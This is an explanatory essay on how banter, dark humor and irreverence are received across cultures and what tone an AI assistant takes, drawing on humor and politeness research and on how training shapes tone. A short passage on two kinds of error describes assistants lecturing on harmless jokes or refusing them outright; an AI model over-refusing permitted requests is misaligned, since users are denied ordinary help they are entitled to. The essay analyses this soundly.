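# Banter, dark humor and irreverence across cultures: what tone should an AI assistant take?

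## What are banter, dark humor and irreverence, and how does an assistant get its tone?

Banter, dark humor and irreverence are kinds of joking that deliberately break a rule of politeness or good taste. Friends trade insults, surgeons joke about death, and satirists mock bishops and presidents. Whether listeners laugh or take offense varies with their country, language, trade and circle of friends. Companies that build AI assistants, which are chat programs based on large language models, usually write one set of rules for an assistant's behavior and release it everywhere, to users who disagree about what is funny.

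A student might type, "Got 19% on my statistics final. Go on, roast me," asking the assistant to mock them for fun. The assistant could tease back, "Guessing on a four-option test gets you 25." It could stay neutral and say, "That is a low mark. Would you like to go over the topics you missed?" Or it could console the student by saying, "I'm so sorry. One exam doesn't define you."

Any reply the assistant gives will have a tone. Teasing the student joins in the joke and treats the failure as something to laugh about. The neutral reply ignores the joke, which a student in the mood for mockery may read as disapproval, or as a machine missing the point. Consoling the student is the most obviously kind reply, but it treats as sad a result the student presented as funny.

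### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Register | The level of formality, familiarity and playfulness of a piece of language, as fitted to a situation | "Kindly return the form" against "just send me the form, mate" |
| Tease | A single playful jab at a person who is present | To a friend who arrives late: "Did you walk here from Portugal?" |
| Banter | An exchange of playful insults or teases that both sides treat as friendly | "Your car sounds like a tractor." "At least mine starts." |
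| Mock impoliteness | Words that are rude on the surface and that both sides take as a sign of closeness | "Come here, you useless old fool," with a hug at the airport |
| Dark humor | Joking about death, illness, disaster or other grave matters | "That cemetery is so popular, people are dying to get in." |
| Gallows humor | Dark humor from people who themselves face the danger or loss | A patient to the surgeon: "If this goes wrong, expect a one-star review." |
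| Irreverence | Deliberate lack of deference toward persons, institutions or beliefs that others hold in respect | Calling a coronation "a very expensive hat fitting" |

Researchers disagree about what counts as teasing. The survey article *Teasing* uses the word for a range of joking practices that could offend, and describes them as common across cultures. *No Aggression, Only Teasing* (Dynel, 2008) defines a tease more narrowly, as a remark that aims at solidarity even when it looks aggressive. It treats putdowns as a separate category, and banter as teases traded over several turns. This settles by definition an old dispute about whether humor mainly expresses aggression or builds rapport, but it is less help to the target, who still has to work out whether a remark was a tease or a putdown.

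*The complexity of non-seriousness* (O'Driscoll, 2024) describes mock impoliteness as a positive attitude disguised as a negative one, and treats its seriousness as a matter of degree on two separate scales, one for the feeling and one for the claim the words make. The two can differ widely, as in the exam tease, where the hostility is pretend but the claim that the student did worse than chance may be true.

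### Why the same words can please or wound

In *Interaction Ritual*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1967) offered a reason why no reply to the student's message can be neutral. He argued that in every encounter a person acts out a "line", a pattern of words and gestures that expresses a view of the situation and the people in it. Others will read a line into the behavior whether or not the person intended one. Face is "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through that line. The student is taking the line of a good sport who can laugh at a bad result.

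The rules of self-respect and considerateness together lead people to accept each other's lines, often without really agreeing with them. By that standard, the tease supports the student's face, while the consolation undercuts it despite its warmth. People also build their later responses on the line someone first takes, so dropping it causes confusion. An assistant that roasts a user for three messages and then turns serious will be jarring, even if seriousness is right. Goffman expected societies to differ in what they demand of a self-respecting person, and a group's own rules to determine how much feeling its members attach to face.

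Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, used face to explain why speakers of different languages build polite sentences in such similar ways. They divided it into positive face, the want for approval and fellow-feeling, and negative face, the want for freedom from interference. Criticism threatens positive face, and a request threatens negative face. Kotthoff (1996), in *Impoliteness and conversational joking*, notes that Brown and Levinson generally class joking as a technique of *positive* politeness, even though a tease is on its surface criticism. A joke relies on background knowledge and values that speaker and hearer share, so making one is a way of stressing what they have in common.

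An assistant lacks the shared background that old friends bring to banter. It has one line of text from a stranger and has to guess the rest. Irreverence is harder still because it can offend people who are usually not in the conversation, such as believers, monarchists or the family of a dead politician, and the user's consent does not cover them. Other scholars have disputed whether the two-wants model holds in every culture.

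The anthropologist Gregory Bateson's account of play offers one explanation of how people know that an insult is a joke. In January 1952, he watched two young monkeys playing at the Fleishhacker Zoo in San Francisco. Their moves were similar to those of combat but not quite the same, and both animals evidently understood them as "not combat". In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson (1972) concluded that the monkeys must be exchanging a second kind of signal, a message about their messages, which amounts to "this is play". This message creates a psychological frame in which "the playful nip denotes the bite" but not the hostility a bite would express. Bateson compared such a frame to the one around a picture, which shows viewers that they should interpret the picture differently from the wallpaper.

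Most such signals stay implicit, and they can fail. In Bateson's example, a peace ceremony in the Andaman Islands, each side is free to strike the other ritually, but sometimes a participant mistakes a ritual blow for a real one and the ceremony becomes a battle. Some games, such as the hazing of new members, are built around the question "Is this play?" Friends in a room can show that they are playing with a grin, a tone of voice or a shove, while a text assistant and its user have only wording, punctuation and emoji. "Go on, roast me" is an unusually clear marker, but "Got 19% lol" is a poor one because "lol" can signal amusement or cover embarrassment.

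The frame explains how people recognize a joke, but not why some plainly marked jokes amuse and others disgust. Older theories trace humor to incongruity, a feeling of superiority or the release of tension. McGraw and Warren (2010), in *Benign Violations*, point out that accidentally killing a loved one could involve all three, yet nobody would laugh. In their account, humor requires a person to see a situation as a violation of how the world ought to be and, at the same time, as benign. A violation can seem benign because another norm permits it, because the person cares little about the norm it breaks, or because it feels distant.

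In the first of their five experiments, 66 people on a university campus read short scenarios in two versions. In one scenario, a father tells his son to do whatever he wishes with his remains, and the son either buries the ashes or snorts them. Readers reported laughing at 44% of the offending versions and 5% of the ordinary ones. In the second experiment, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis watched 73 people read the ashes story. Of those who could see the act as both wrong and not wrong, 44% smiled or laughed, compared with 13% of those who saw it only one way. The third experiment varied the harm in an indecent story about a pet, and 61% found it amusing when the animal seemed content, compared with 28% when it whined.

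The fourth experiment is the most relevant to the problem of differing audiences. Students read that a church was raffling off a Hummer, a large and showy car, to attract members. Churchgoers and non-churchgoers reported disgust at almost the same rate (65% and 69%), but 92% of the non-churchgoers were amused, compared with 62% of the churchgoers. Both groups noticed the violation but differed in how much the norm mattered to them. The comparison included only 39 people, and churchgoers may differ from non-churchgoers in other traits that affect a sense of humor. The fifth experiment, on distance, is the least reliable because priming effects of the kind it tested have a poor record of replication. Students who had first plotted two points far apart on a grid found an obscene story funnier than students who had plotted them close together (73% against 39%).

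All five samples came from university campuses, so the experiments do not compare cultures. In Medical Xpress' *People think immoral behavior is funny* (2010), McGraw gives an expert's explanation of a familiar pattern, though he does not measure it. He says comedies do less well abroad than action films because "the ways that violations can be benign differ from culture to culture", while physical comedy does well abroad because anyone can see what has gone wrong.

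The theory is easy to fit to any joke after the fact, since anyone who laughed must have found the violation benign, so it is more useful for predicting how people will react. Drawing on earlier research, McGraw and Warren say that people enjoy a tease more when it is indirect, exaggerated, and about something that isn't central to how they see themselves. The exam tease above is accurate, so a wild overstatement ("the university is naming a disaster fund after you") would be safer. Either tease would be riskier with someone who hopes to become a statistician than with someone who took statistics as a chore.

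### Where an assistant's tone comes from

An assistant's tone is the product of five steps. The first four come before the user types anything.

The developer first trains a model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a passage in nearly any tone that the collection contains, from a condolence letter to a heated forum argument, but has no settled manner of its own. This stage can favor one culture's taste because English outweighs most languages in such collections, so the training text includes far more examples of English-language joking than of, say, Tamil joking. A filter that discards pages with rude words discards affectionate rudeness along with abuse.

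The next stage uses human ratings. Annotators, paid by the developer or a contractor to label text, compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Suppose seven raters in ten prefer the neutral answer to the exam message and three prefer the tease. The neutral answer then scores about 0.85 higher. Training then adjusts the assistant to produce high-scoring replies, and if the adjustment is strong, the assistant gives the neutral answer nearly every time instead of seven times in ten. A minority taste among the raters can therefore almost disappear from the assistant's replies, and a taste that no rater holds never enters the ratings. The assistant's tone therefore depends partly on where the raters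 live and who wrote their guidelines.

The developer also writes a model specification, a description of how the model should behave. Staff can use it to instruct raters, produce example conversations and have other models grade replies. Somebody has to interpret words like "friendly", "respectful" and "tasteful", for example by deciding whether the exam tease is respectful, and where that person grew up can influence the decision.

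A business that builds a product on the model then adds its own instructions, which users normally do not see. A bank may ask for formal courtesy and a game studio for a sarcastic pirate. These instructions are likely to be biased toward the company's home market, because the company writes them with customers in one country in mind and later offers the product in many others.

The user's own words and settings are the last influence on tone. A user can ask for bluntness, pick a personality from a menu where the product has one, or write in a way that invites a joke. This is the most legitimate way for local taste to shape the tone, because users are speaking for themselves, but it has limits. Many people never open the settings, so they get the default tone, which the assistant uses when nobody has asked for anything else. The language a user writes in is only weak evidence of their local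 taste, since "Roast me" could come from Manchester, Manila or Lagos. The assistant can also draw only on what the earlier steps left in place, so a user who asks for a style of banter that is rare in the training text may get a caricature of it.

### Two kinds of error

An assistant can joke where joking is unwelcome, for example by roasting a student who is putting a brave face on losing a scholarship, or by answering a question about funeral costs with a pun. It can also be stiff or preachy where joking is normal. It might answer banter with a customer-service paragraph, add a lecture on sensitivity to a harmless joke about death, or refuse to write the joke at all. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

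Unless the assistant gets better at reading the user, making it more playful leads to more unwelcome jokes, and making it more careful leads to more stiffness. Only better information about the user reduces both errors. Let *p* be the probability that the user would welcome a joke, *a* the harm of an unwelcome one, and *b* the harm of stiffness toward someone who wanted one. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *a* from joking and *p* × *b* from holding back, so joking does less expected harm when *p* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). If an unwelcome joke does four times as much harm as stiffness, that threshold is 80%. For a joke about a recent death, where the ratio might be fifty to one, it is 98%.

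The exam message probably clears the first bar, because the student asked. But the sizes of *a* and *b* depend on custom. Where friends show affection through insult, *b* is large because a careful reply can come across as a snub. Where mocking a failure shames a whole family, *a* is large. Developers are also likely to notice *a* more than *b*, since a cruel joke ends up in screenshots and news stories, while a user who finds the assistant prim mostly just stops joking with it.

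## How do the rules for teasing differ between cultures?

In 1983 the British linguist Geoffrey Leech formulated the banter principle, a rule for showing affection through insult. As *A Pragmatic Study of Banter in Austen's Pride and Prejudice* (2016) quotes it, a speaker who wants to show solidarity says something "obviously untrue" and "obviously impolite" to the hearer. Because the remark is too plainly false to be meant, the hearer infers that the speaker is being friendly. The hearer can't reason this way if the insult might be true.

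In *Where does ‘banter’ come from?*, the linguist Trudgill gives the example of someone who says they have been working flat out for 16 hours, and a friend who replies, "Been taking things a bit easy today then, have you?" The accusation is absurd, so it works as sympathy. Trudgill says that because people can safely be rude only to those they know and like, a speaker can also show liking for a near-stranger by being rude to them. He thinks this generally works in the British Isles but is risky elsewhere, including parts of the United States, where people may hear plain rudeness even if the speaker is smiling. He bases this on experience and reports, not measurement. If he is right, an assistant, as a stranger, would need the kind of British banter that is least likely to work in other cultures.

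Leech requires the insult to be false, but the blogger homosabiens argues in *Banter* that banter calls out a real lapse, while making clear that the person is still welcome and the loss is small. Telling a student with 19% that guessing would have earned 25% fails Leech's test because it is true, but it passes the blogger's if the student already knows that the friend thinks no less of them.

In some societies, people may insult certain relatives. The anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown gave the classic account of these "joking relationships" in 1940. Custom allows, and sometimes requires, one person to tease another, who must not take offense. The two are often a man and his wife's brother or sister. Marriage joins two families whose interests still differ, and Radcliffe-Brown argued that compulsory joking lets in-laws express both friendliness and hostility without a quarrel. Strict avoidance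 can serve the same purpose, so a man who has to joke with his wife's sister may have to keep away from her mother. Who insults whom matters much more than the wording. Anthropologists still use the idea. Heath's *Banter as transformative practice*, for example, applies it to a swimming club in the UK.

The linguist William Labov worked out a precise rule from the ritual insults that Black American boys and young men traded in Harlem in the 1960s. A speaker insults someone close to the target, usually the target's mother, in front of an audience. For the remark to count as a ritual insult, the target must believe both that the speaker thinks it's false and that the speaker knows the target also thinks it's false. "Your mother's so old she babysat Moses" meets both conditions, but "Your mother can't pay the rent" may meet neither.

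Labov could tell ritual insults from personal ones by the replies. Players answered a ritual insult with another insult, and the audience judged which was better. They answered a personal insult with a denial or an excuse, which showed that they had taken it as a statement of fact. Mild, plausible insults are therefore riskier than wild ones. The game is also hard for outsiders, who may not know, for example, that a player's family is behind on the rent. In 1983 Thomas Kochman objected that true insults can also be part of the play, and that much depends on how the target decides to take them. Even then, a player needs to know the target well enough to guess how they will react.

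### Similar insults, different limits

Men in north-west Britain and in Australia both use jocular mockery, which makes light of something a person has said or done, and jocular abuse, which is playful name-calling. People in both places value "not taking yourself too seriously", so taking offense at a joke reflects badly on a man. In *Jocular mockery as interactional practice in everyday Anglo-Australian conversation*, Haugh (2014) found that such mockery is a recognizable and recurring part of ordinary talk among Anglo-Australians. This evidence suggests that an assistant could use the same banter in both places.

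Cultures can differ in which teases cause offence. *What makes teasing impolite in Australian and British English?* (Sinkeviciute, 2017) examines the 2012 British and Australian seasons of *Big Brother*, a reality show in which strangers share a house under constant filming. Housemates in both countries resented teases that lacked affection or amused others at the target's expense. British housemates also took jokes about their characteristics or belongings as personal attacks. Australians were more likely to object to jokes that excluded the target or disrupted group harmony.

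The Australian complaint fits the ideal of "mateship", in which friends treat one another as equals. Friends can confirm this equality by taking turns being mocked, but they deny it when a joke leaves one of them outside the group. Kotthoff traces a similar distinction, between laughter that includes and laughter that excludes, back to 1928. However, the comparison rests on one season from each country, and television producers chose the casts partly for their willingness to perform. A few easily offended housemates could account for much of the difference.

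The same two houses also show why laughter is weak evidence that a tease went well. *Everything he says to me it's like he stabs me*, a later chapter by Sinkeviciute, compares how housemates reacted to teases in front of others with what they said about them when the others couldn't hear. In company, people tend to react as their culture expects. Where people admire those who can take a joke, a hurt target has good reason to laugh, so laughter is least reliable where banter is strongest. Developers who count "haha" in users' replies as approval may likewise mistake hurt for enjoyment.

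Comparisons across languages are harder, but they also suggest that cultures share forms of teasing and differ in its limits. Joking mockery was pervasive in two Facebook communities, one British and one Spanish, though each sample had only about 6,200 words. *You're such an idiot, but I'm only joking* (Napoli, 2024) compared how British and Italian men and women judge particular teases. Each person read nine short scenes in an online questionnaire and rated a joke in each from 1 (not offensive at all) to 6 (extremely offensive). The British and Italian versions had the same content, with different names for the characters.

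In nearly all the jokes, a close friend teases the target in front of other friends. After a missed phone call, a friend says, "I'd have ignored you as well." A host thanks a guest for washing two cups and says the guest can mop the floor too. Another friend says the target looks tired enough to scare the ticket clerks, and a foreign acquaintance mocks British humor in general. The choice of jokes follows a framework by the linguist Helen Spencer-Oatey, who separates face from "sociality rights", the fair treatment and company that people feel others owe them. The joke about looking tired threatens face, while the one about mopping plays with fair treatment.

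Napoli found that the effect of a rater's language and culture (British or Italian) on how offensive a joke seemed depended on the kind of threat and the rater's gender. A claim like "Italians are more easily offended by teasing" is therefore too simple to guide an assistant, even if some average difference exists.

The questionnaire also removes much of the difficulty of real teasing, because readers know from the instructions that every joke is made in a joking tone and that the friend never means to offend. The ratings therefore measure what people will tolerate once they know a remark is a joke, but not how well they would recognize one.

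National reputation is a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. Writers for English and Italian newspapers and websites strongly associate irony and similar mock politeness with the British. That is evidence of how people imagine the British, and a model that learns from such writing will learn this image along with real conversation.

### Teasing where outsiders might not expect it

Two pieces of research count against having an assistant tease in London and be formal in Asia, a plan that assumes banter is mainly a British and Australian custom.

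*Culture and Teasing* (Campos, Keltner, Beck and colleagues, 2007) compared Asian Americans with European Americans in four studies. Campos and colleagues reasoned that a tease slightly lowers the target's self-regard but strengthens the relationship, so people from cultures that put less weight on standing out favorably from others should mind being teased less. Asian Americans did see more friendly intent in the people who teased them, and they reported that being teased was more pleasant. Neither the teasers' behavior nor the targets' personalities or general biases in judging other people's motives explained the difference. Campos and colleagues suggest that childhood teasing may better prepare Asian American children to overlook the insult and enjoy the closeness.

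The finding goes against the common assumption that concern for group harmony makes people avoid mockery. It is also easy to overgeneralize, because "Asian American" covers families from countries with very different customs, and growing up in the United States is different from growing up in Seoul or Manila.

Walkinshaw (2016), in *Teasing in informal contexts in English as an Asian lingua franca*, studied people from across Asia who speak English together because they share no first language. The study used recorded conversations from the Asian Corpus of English that were informal and involved no task. Teasing was common. Speakers mocked one another, traded insults and cheerfully agreed when someone criticized themselves, and no target expressed offense.

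Friendly teasing, then, does not require a shared culture. But the last result calls for caution, because people can take offense without expressing it, as the *Big Brother* research showed. Teasing is also most likely to succeed in informal talk among people who get along.

### How people show that a tease is a tease

The speakers in Walkinshaw's conversations used laughter, a higher voice and exaggerated words to show that their teases were playful. Only exaggeration carries over fully into text, so written teases have to rely on it more.

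Some signals that teasing is playful belong to a single group. Lytra (2007), in *Teasing in contact encounters*, studied a circle of eleven ten-year-olds at a primary school in Athens, six from the Greek majority and five Turkish speakers of Roma heritage. She recorded about 30 hours of talk at the school, mostly in 1999. When one girl found a bad spelling mistake in a boy's homework, she announced in an exaggerated voice that she was going to kill him. Her Turkish-speaking friend joined in by repeating the misspelled word in a high, choking voice. The children also signaled play with nicknames, clapping, sing-song rhythms, mock hair-pulling, switches between languages, and the Greek particles *re* and *vre*, which have no English translation.

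The children in Lytra's study almost never said "just joking", and Lytra offers two reasons. Earlier research on Greek conversation found that speakers seldom announce that they are playing and leave listeners to work it out. The children had also been at school together for four years, so they rarely needed to explain themselves. Research on other children suggests that such disclaimers are more useful between people who do not know each other well. An assistant that jokes in Greek is a stranger, so it has more need of a disclaimer, but a Greek reader may find the disclaimer out of place.

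A disclaimer may not help much anyway. Kruger, Gordon and Kuban (2006), in *Intentions in Teasing*, found that targets often miss a teaser's good intentions, and are unmoved by them, even when the teaser tries to soften the remark. Because the teaser knows the intention is kind and the target has only the words and delivery to go on, targets tend to find a tease considerably more malicious than the teaser does. Anyone who writes or rates jokes for an assistant is closer to the teaser's position than to the user's.

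### What happens when strangers joke

Most of this research involves friends or people who live together, but a first meeting is a closer comparison for an assistant. In *Divided by a common language?*, Haugh and Weinglass (2018) examined 30 first conversations between adults: ten between two Americans, ten between two Australians, and ten between an American and an Australian. They matched the sets for gender and age and analyzed the first 20 minutes of each conversation.

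Their method drew on a model by Christine Béal and Kerry Mullan, who had compared humor in French and Australian social visits. Béal and Mullan ask four questions about any joke: who makes it and about whom, how it uses language, what purpose it serves, and where it falls in the conversation. These questions are more specific than asking whether the French or the Australians tease more.

Haugh and Weinglass identified 58 "jocular quips", playful remarks that briefly interrupt serious talk. They recorded whether the listener laughed or played along, or merely acknowledged the remark and moved on. Listeners merely acknowledged 27% of quips in American pairs, 21% in Australian pairs and 68% in mixed pairs.

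In two of the conversations, a speaker joked when asked what they would do with a degree. Cole, an American, said he would retire after being asked about a doctorate in economics, and the American who had asked him laughed. Gina, an Australian, was asked much the same question about a degree in Italian and linguistics. She said she hadn't thought very far ahead when she picked the course and laughed, and her American listener said, "Yeah."

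Americans and Australians both laughed readily at their own compatriots' quips, and in the mixed pairs, flat responses came equally from both nationalities. These numbers don't support the obvious explanation that the two have different senses of humor. Haugh and Weinglass argue instead that speakers often use a quip to invite the listener to join a group, or to share a mocking attitude toward one. When an American called Chad said he hoped the Americans his Australian partner had met in Taipei "weren't too crazy", the partner couldn't tell whether Chad counted himself among the crazy ones, so laughing might have insulted him.

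They suggest two further reasons. Quips often rely on local knowledge, such as what an honors year is at an Australian university. People may also be more careful when they see a meeting as intercultural, and hold back a laugh they would have given at home.

The sample is small. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance is about 0.0015, but the test treats all 58 quips as independent, and several could come from the same awkward pair. The result still matters for an assistant, because the mixed pairs lacked a quick way to establish what they had in common, and learning the "Australian style" would not solve that problem.

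### Is "teasing" an English idea?

Goddard (2018), in *Joking, kidding, teasing*, argues that "joke" and "tease" carry meanings peculiar to English and have no exact equivalents even in French or German. A researcher who counts "teasing" in another language is therefore using an English category and may miss distinctions that speakers of that language care about. Goddard thinks that giving the word a technical definition does not easily solve this problem.

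Goddard's alternative is to describe humor with a few dozen simple words, such as "someone", "good", "say" and "want", that he and his colleagues believe every language can express. "Mockery" becomes saying something bad, or very bad, about someone else, and "deception" becomes saying something one knows is not true. Leech's banter principle would roughly be that someone says something very bad about another person, knows it is not true, knows the other person knows this, and wants that person to feel something good because of it. Researchers can ask whether people in a given place do this, and what they think of it, without first finding a word for "banter". Goddard also thinks "laugh" has close equivalents in all or most languages, which makes laughter a better starting point than "humor".

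The objection most weakens broad claims that one nation teases more than another, because the result depends heavily on what the researcher counts as teasing. Lancaster University's guide to impoliteness research similarly warns against simply counting insults, since name-calling can strengthen friendship as well as cause offense.

Findings about how people react to a particular remark are more reliable. Haugh and Weinglass defined a quip by its place in the conversation and worked entirely in English. Napoli asked British and Italian readers about the same nine remarks, and they could rate "the greediest person I have ever met" without agreeing on what to call it. Translation can still change how harsh a word like "greedy" sounds, and perhaps what counts as "offensive", so small differences between the two groups are unreliable. The British and Australian comparisons avoid translation, but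 two English-speaking countries can still use the word "tease" differently.

The objection also applies to a developer's specification. An instruction such as "tease the user gently" is written in English, and a model that follows it in Korean or Turkish may still tease according to English-speaking conventions.

### Differences within a country

Country is a crude unit for comparing how people tease. The difference Campos and colleagues found was between two ethnic groups in the same country. The evidence that British and Australian mockery are similar comes from talk among men, so it shows little about women in either place. Napoli's results depended on gender as well as nationality. Haugh and Weinglass found no significant effect of gender or age, but they had too few pairs of each kind to rule one out.

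Hay (2002), in *Male Cheerleaders and Wanton Women*, complained that much of the writing on gender and joking was anecdotal and that none of it systematically examined friends relaxing together. She collected 18 conversations, each among four New Zealand friends. Six groups were all women, six were all men and six had two of each. Everyone was Pakeha, a New Zealander of European descent. Because the groups shared a nationality and ethnic background and were all made up of friends, comparing them could show whether people joke differently when the other sex is present. A single average for New Zealand would hide any such effect.

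Teasing also varies with status, relationships and roles at work. In college fraternities, low-status members tease more gently than high-status ones, and in couples, more satisfied partners tease more gently than less satisfied ones. Schnurr (2017) used more than 40 hours of recorded workplace talk to show that leaders in New Zealand, Hong Kong and the UK often made jokes at their own expense to play down their rank, build solidarity or answer criticism. The leadership role produced similar humor in all three places, despite their quite different reputations for formality.

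The effect of social class on humor can also vary by country. In Japan, people of higher class are more likely to use humor that builds relationships, according to *In Japan, individuals of higher social class engage in other-oriented humor*. This pattern differs from earlier results in the United States, Europe, South America and West Asia. Adjusting an assistant's humor for class in a way that suits American users could therefore be wrong for Japanese users.

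The Athens playground study is the best evidence that a small group can matter more than the larger ones its members belong to. The children came from two language communities with an uneasy history, but after four years together they shared nicknames and routines that drew on both languages, and a child from another school might have understood very little of them. None of this research measures how much the rules for teasing vary between countries and how much within them, but it suggests that a user's country is a weak guide to whether that user wants to be teased. What the user has already said in the conversation is probably a better guide.

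### One tease in two houses

Suppose some housemates have just finished a large dinner, and one of them, Luke, tells a friend who has had three helpings, "You are the greediest person I have ever met." The line is one of Napoli's nine jokes. The two *Big Brother* houses suggest how people in Britain and Australia might react differently to it, though the details that follow are inferred from general patterns.

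The target of the joke makes the clearest difference. Greed is a personal characteristic, so the remark is the kind British housemates disliked. Luke would be safer in the British house with "That lasagna never stood a chance", which jokes about the meal, not the friend's character. In the Australian house the original line is less risky, but "Next time we'll eat before you get here" is riskier because it excludes the friend from the group.

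*Closeness* matters in both houses. A friend of many years knows that Luke does not really object to the third helping, but a friend of one week has to guess. Luke can help by including himself in the tease, for example by saying "We're both a disgrace." This offers the kind of shared membership that the mixed American and Australian pairs found hard to establish. An assistant cannot honestly include itself this way, because it doesn't eat. Whether it has the standing to tease at all is a separate question.

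A flat or irritated tone would spoil the joke in either country, since both sets of housemates resented teasing without affection. Luke can grin, or exaggerate the accusation until nobody could believe it. His friend wouldn't see the grin in a text message, and "the greediest person I have ever met" may not be absurd enough to work without it, especially if the friend worries about eating.

The same tease can have a different effect depending on its *audience*. If Luke looks at his friend while he says it, the joke is between the two of them, but if he looks around the table for laughs, he is entertaining the others at his friend's expense, which housemates in both countries resented. The friend will probably laugh either way, but may later complain about Luke behind his back.

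## Who may joke about death and disaster, and when is such a joke a sign of distress?

A person being teased can answer back, but a joke about death may be about a stranger who has just died, or about the person telling it. Whether the joke offends depends heavily on who tells it and who overhears it.

In 1942 the sociologist Antonin Obrdlik described how Czechs joked under German occupation. *Sanity through Insanity* (Yoshimura, Bilbrey and colleagues, 2024) quotes his observation that gallows humor "bears marks of the particular group" that makes and accepts it. He argued that such jokes strengthen the morale of the oppressed and undermine that of the oppressors. According to *Senior Project*, a student paper from the University of California, Los Angeles, he also treated the jokes as an index of morale that an observer could use to judge a people's strength. It is hard to hold both views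 at once, because if joking is the evidence that morale is high, it can't also show that joking raised it.

### What the jokes do for the people who make them

Much of the later research concerns people who deal with death in their jobs. Yoshimura and colleagues recount a firefighter's story about a crew that failed to revive a man in an all-you-can-eat sushi restaurant. On the way back a colleague said, "Well, that was all he could eat," and the crew couldn't stop laughing. The firefighter thought it took the tension away.

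Mercer, Morgan and Lotto (2024) interviewed ten British paramedics for *A qualitative exploration of the views of paramedics*, who gave similar reasons for joking. They said joking got them through the day and drew crews together, and one said they laughed more at events surrounding a death than at the death itself. They also saw drawbacks. Some described growing detached from their own experiences, and one said the habit "creeps into family and personal life". All ten had links to the same university and joined the study by word of mouth, which may help explain why they thought paramedics share a sense of humor.

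In *Facing the unknown COVID-19 pandemic*, nurses and nursing assistants in three European countries described gallows humor between colleagues during the pandemic. Patients joke about death too. *Humor Assessment and Interventions in Palliative Care*, a research review, reports that patients start most of the humor in hospice care and that it helps them distance themselves from their own death. In one study it covers, 45 of 100 people with advanced cancer put keeping their sense of humor among their ten most important end-of-life wishes.

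People clearly believe that this humor helps them, but measurements only partly support this. Yoshimura and colleagues asked 93 US veterans and serving soldiers how they joked, how connected they felt to other people, and where they would place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Those who used more dark humor felt no closer to other veterans and no more distant from family or civilian friends. Those who joked more at their own expense rated their lives lower, by about 0.6 of a step for each point on a seven-point humor scale. One survey can't establish whether unhappiness leads to such jokes or the jokes deepen it. The sample was also too small to rule out modest effects, and the questions covered mocking oneself and others, not joking about death.

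Who the joke is about may matter more than how dark it is. Yoshimura and colleagues describe a study of police who investigate child exploitation. Joking about offenders was not linked to work-related stress, but joking about victims was linked to more stress, heavier drinking and less support from others. There is little evidence on ambulance crews. Lancaster and Phillips (2021), in *How does the use of humour in the UK ambulance service affect...?*, searched nine databases for British research since 2005 on joking and paramedics' well-being and found four eligible studies.

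### The insider rule

Workers in these jobs describe much the same unwritten rule, that jokes which are fine among colleagues are offensive in front of the family. One paramedic told Mercer and colleagues that the humor was "appropriately inappropriate for the correct audience". Law enforcement staff in *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* did not expect outsiders to understand their jokes. One technician was offended by a joke when new to the work and only later saw it as a way of coping. Crime scene investigators sometimes use dark jokes to test who belongs.

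All this is good evidence of what insiders believe but much weaker evidence of what offends outsiders, because the researchers mostly asked insiders. In *A bite of dark chocolate?*, Kim, Luo and Ng (2023) surveyed 710 staff in New Zealand mental health services, but no patients or relatives. They reported that 79% of the staff called black humor beneficial, which is a generous figure because it counts both "sometimes" and "always" as a yes.

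Insiders don't agree among themselves, either. In the same survey, 82% of European staff saw a benefit, compared with 66% of Māori and Pasifika staff. The figure was 68% among people who spoke English as a second language and 81% among the rest. In *Young medical doctors' perspectives on professionalism*, a junior hospital doctor in Pakistan recalls a more senior doctor who would ask the team, "How many elderly patients did you kill today?" The junior doctor found this depressing, despite working on the ward too.

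The rule also assumes that colleagues can keep their jokes among themselves, which is harder online. Jarmund, Tollefsen and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics and patients' portrayals of Norwegian social media memes*, collected 2,269 posts from 18 public Instagram accounts that share medical and nursing jokes. They judged 24% of the 491 posts about patients to be offensive. By their counts, the share was 45% for posts about vulnerable patients, such as confused elderly people, and 14% for the other patient posts. Posts about vulnerable patients nevertheless tended to get more likes. The researchers rated the posts themselves, so this study doesn't include patients' opinions either.

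The hospice findings suggest drawing the line instead between people who bear the loss and people who don't. A dying man may joke about his funeral in front of his family, and a nurse may laugh along, but it would be presumptuous for her to make the joke first. A job title is only a rough guide to who bears the loss. *Do Dark Humour Users Have Dark Tendencies?* notes that early research looked at jokes by the victims of a misfortune, but that people whom the subject doesn't directly affect often use and enjoy dark humor too.

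An AI assistant hasn't suffered a loss and isn't part of a crew, so it has no insider's standing to joke about death, but it can follow a user's lead. If a paramedic asks for a darkly funny farewell speech for a colleague, the assistant can write it in the crew's style of humor, perhaps after asking whether families will be there. It can't verify that the user is a paramedic, but a false claim does little harm if the speech stays private.

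### How much distance a disaster needs

If people laugh at violations that seem benign, distance should make a tragedy funnier by making it less threatening. McGraw, Warren and colleagues (2012), in *Too Close for Comfort, or Too Far to Care?*, reasoned that distance should also make a small mishap less funny, by removing what little threat it had. They asked 87 students whether an accident would be funnier if it had happened yesterday or five years ago. Five years ago was the choice of 99% for being hit by a car, but only 18% for stubbing a toe.

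Another 90 students read an online exchange in which a woman realizes that her text-message donations to Haiti have cost her real money. When she had lost $1,880, students found it funnier if they imagined her as a stranger (2.65 on a scale from 0 to 5) than as a friend (2.18, *d* = 0.35). When she had lost $50, they found it funnier if they imagined her as a friend (2.69) than as a stranger (2.00, *d* = 0.48). The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

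The evidence on physical distance is weaker. McGraw and colleagues showed 350 adults a picture of either a man with a finger poking out of his eye socket or a man with a frozen beard, and varied its size and position to make it look near or far. People found the gruesome picture slightly funnier when it looked far away (*d* = 0.27) and the beard slightly funnier when it looked close (*d* = 0.28). The result for the gruesome picture narrowly missed statistical significance, and even when that picture looked far away, its average rating was only 0.90 out of 5. Changing how far away a picture looks is also a poor test of how living far from a real disaster affects people's sense of humor about it.

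After Hurricane Sandy struck the eastern United States in October 2012, McGraw and two colleagues had people rate jokes about the storm at intervals. In *The Rise and Fall of Humor* (2014), they report that amusement rose until about five weeks after the storm and then declined, all within roughly 100 days. They attribute this to the damage being too threatening to laugh at initially and too remote to be worth joking about later.

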